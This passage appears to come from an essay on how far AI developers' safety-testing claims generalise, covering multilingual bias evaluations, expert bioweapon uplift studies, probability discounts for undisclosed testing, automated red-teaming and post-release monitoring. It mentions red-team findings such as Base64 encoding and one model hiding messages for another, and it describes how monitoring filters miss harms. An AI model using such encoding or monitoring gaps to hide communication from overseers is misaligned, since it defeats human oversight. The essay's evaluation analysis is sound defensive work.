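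The questions concern American politics, so this result needs only a small discount for who the test was about when applied to American users writing in English. The five questions on each topic probably overlap, so together they provide less evidence than 500 independent tests would.

How well the test covers a user in Jakarta depends partly on how many of its questions dealt with Indonesian politics. Given where the topics came from, probably few or none did. The grading may be a problem too. OpenAI used GPT-5 to judge the answers, with instructions that OpenAI had refined by comparing them with model answers. In Indonesia, adding "PKI" to the usual name for the failed coup of 1965 blames the Communist Party for it. A grader tuned on arguments about the US border might treat both names as neutral.

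OpenAI began with US English and wrote that early results from elsewhere suggested its framework "generalizes globally". Its evidence was that the main types of bias, such as presenting opinions as the model's own or covering only one side, were consistent across regions. This doesn't show that the amount of bias was consistent too. A chatbot could take sides in the same way in English and Indonesian, but ten times as often in Indonesian.

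OpenAI also applied its grader to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This sample extends beyond American topics, because users ask about whatever they like. But OpenAI acknowledged that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The figure also isn't broken down by country, and it excludes any biases the grader didn't recognize.

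Other research doesn't yet fill this gap. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* notes that there is little evidence on how political bias varies between languages. Its test uses 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 issues taken from national news outlets in the US and China. News from both countries is a better guide to what people there argue about than translated American questions. A similar set of prompts for Indonesia would let readers replace much of the discount with a measurement.

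### Specialist laboratory work

The claim that a model can't replace a leading specialist in developing a new biological or chemical weapon needs a very different discount. Anthropic made this claim about Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. It relied partly on ratings by experts in virology, biosecurity, and biological and chemical defence, none of whom rated the model on a par with a world-leading expert.

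Geography matters much less here, because a cell culture that needs to be kept at 37°C needs that temperature in any country. The participants also generally used a version of the model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so the results concern what the model knows, not how well its refusals work in different languages.

Expertise largely determines p. Reviewers found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, and that others carried them forward. Its science fellows, who helped with the testing for the first time, needed their specialist knowledge just to ask useful questions.

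In Kaur's example, an expert campaign has a 90% chance of finding a dangerous ability if it exists. By the formula, one such campaign that found nothing would lower the probability that the ability exists from 30% to about 4%. Eighty tests by people who can't tell a working protocol from a broken one would leave it at 30%.

Experts can also be too quick to see danger. If they are as likely to raise the alarm about a safe model as about a dangerous one, their verdict carries no information, by Kaur's calculation. A developer should therefore show its experts some models it knows to be weak, without telling them which ones.

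Which backgrounds matter still depends on the exact claim. Tests by experts alone can't show whether a model helps beginners. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats using either the internet or one of two versions of the model. Novices had to take part because the claim was partly about them, and experts in dangerous pathogens helped write the questions and marking scheme. Where testers come from would matter again if the developer claimed that its model refuses such questions in every language.

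### When the card is silent

If a developer publishes nothing about its testers, that is not evidence that they were almost all American or that they were remarkably varied. Silence is too common to reveal much about a team, even if a developer with an impressive one would want to advertise it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result for which a developer had given both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Companies that leave out such basic figures may well leave out flattering details about their testers too.

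If a developer doesn't disclose how many tests it ran, a reader can weigh several possibilities. Suppose a red team is equally likely to have run 80 tests in Dutch or none, and the developer reports no failure. With the same illustrative inputs, the probability of the flaw is about 18%. This is slightly higher than the average of 30% (no tests) and 0.7% (80 tests), because a flaw is more likely to go unreported if nobody looked for it.

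Under this method, a developer that discloses two Dutch tests leaves the reader at 28%, while a competitor that discloses nothing leaves the reader at 18%. These are reasonable estimates, because the competitor may have done more testing, but using them to choose products would reward companies for saying nothing.

Buyers can avoid this by counting only the testing that a developer has disclosed. A Dutch school comparing two chatbots would then treat the silent company as having run no Dutch tests, and leave the probability at 30%. The school wouldn't be accusing the company of having a skewed team, and the company could improve its position by publishing a count of its Dutch conversations. The school could also ask Dutch-speaking staff to test the chatbot. With p = 0.05, 41 independent tests with no finding would bring the probability just below 5%.

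### Whether automated tests fill the gaps

A developer might object that its human testers are only a small part of the process. Automated tests can run thousands of prompts in any language, so it may not matter if nobody on the red team spoke Dutch.

How much to discount a claim of coverage based on automated testing depends largely on where the prompts come from. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas, took the testers' prompts and had GPT-4 write many more like them. Another GPT-4 system then checked whether ChatGPT had refused each request or made it safe before passing it to the image generator.

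OpenAI can build efficiently on what one tester finds in an afternoon by turning it into a test that it runs on every later version. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could read and write text in Base64, a simple code that makes words look like random characters. OpenAI then tested whether one model could hide a message for another to decode.

But omissions carry over too. If no tester asked for a picture of Daan with a pancake for a head, GPT-4 had no such prompt to imitate. It might invent one, since it knows Dutch, but it is more likely to vary the examples it has. Ten thousand variations would make n in the formula very large but leave p close to zero.

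OpenAI reused material for GPT-4o in a similar way. It based several new measurements on the red teamers' data, sometimes generated more data from what they had found, and converted existing written tests into speech. The converted tests were a quick way to check whether refusals that worked in writing also worked in speech, but they couldn't cover a harm that was missing from the written tests.

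Newer methods rely less on what testers thought of. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built tests from difficult conversations with real users, focusing on those its existing models had handled poorly. Those users include people from Utrecht and Kano, so the tests could contain problems that no red teamer imagined. But a person or program first has to identify an answer as bad.

Half of the prompts in some of Astra's other tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps to show that Astra hadn't just learned to resist particular attacks. But the attacks covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, so they were no more likely than the older tests to uncover a problem with playground insults. OpenAI warned in its account of Astra's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

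### Whether monitoring fills them

Monitoring after release has a great advantage over red teaming because it can cover more conversations than any red team could hold. If each Dutch conversation has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing the flaw, 100,000 independent conversations would almost certainly reveal it.

Again, the result depends on p being above zero. OpenAI monitored GPT-4o's spoken conversations by running a filter over written transcripts. The filter can catch a threat, but not a cruel imitation of someone's accent, because the accent doesn't appear in the transcript. Users can report what filters miss if they know how to and think the company will understand. A twelve-year-old who was just the subject of a rhyme about pancakes may not know how to report it or expect the company to understand, particularly if a classmate was using the chatbot.

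Monitoring also detects a problem only after users have encountered it. Six months after release, it can support a claim that few Dutch users have reported insults. But a promise on release day to monitor isn't evidence that testing covered Dutch, so it is no reason to discount a claim of coverage any less.

### When multilingual tests are independent

Multilingual tests avoid repeating the testers' omissions if people who know each language and place decide what to test, as well as how to phrase it. Asking teachers in Utrecht what their pupils call each other is more likely to turn up the insult *pannenkoek* ("pancake") than translating 1,000 English prompts.

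Judging the answers also takes local knowledge, whether people or programs do it. A developer can use a model as a grader if native speakers have checked its judgements in the language being tested, including on insults the developer planted. The developer should then publish the number of tests and failures for each language.

Even a well-written test loses much of its value if the developer trains the model on the same prompts. The model may learn to refuse those 200 insults but still use others. Kaur therefore recommends that independent bodies keep collections of test prompts and control who can see them. For Dutch, such a body would also need to add new insults regularly, because schoolchildren keep inventing them.
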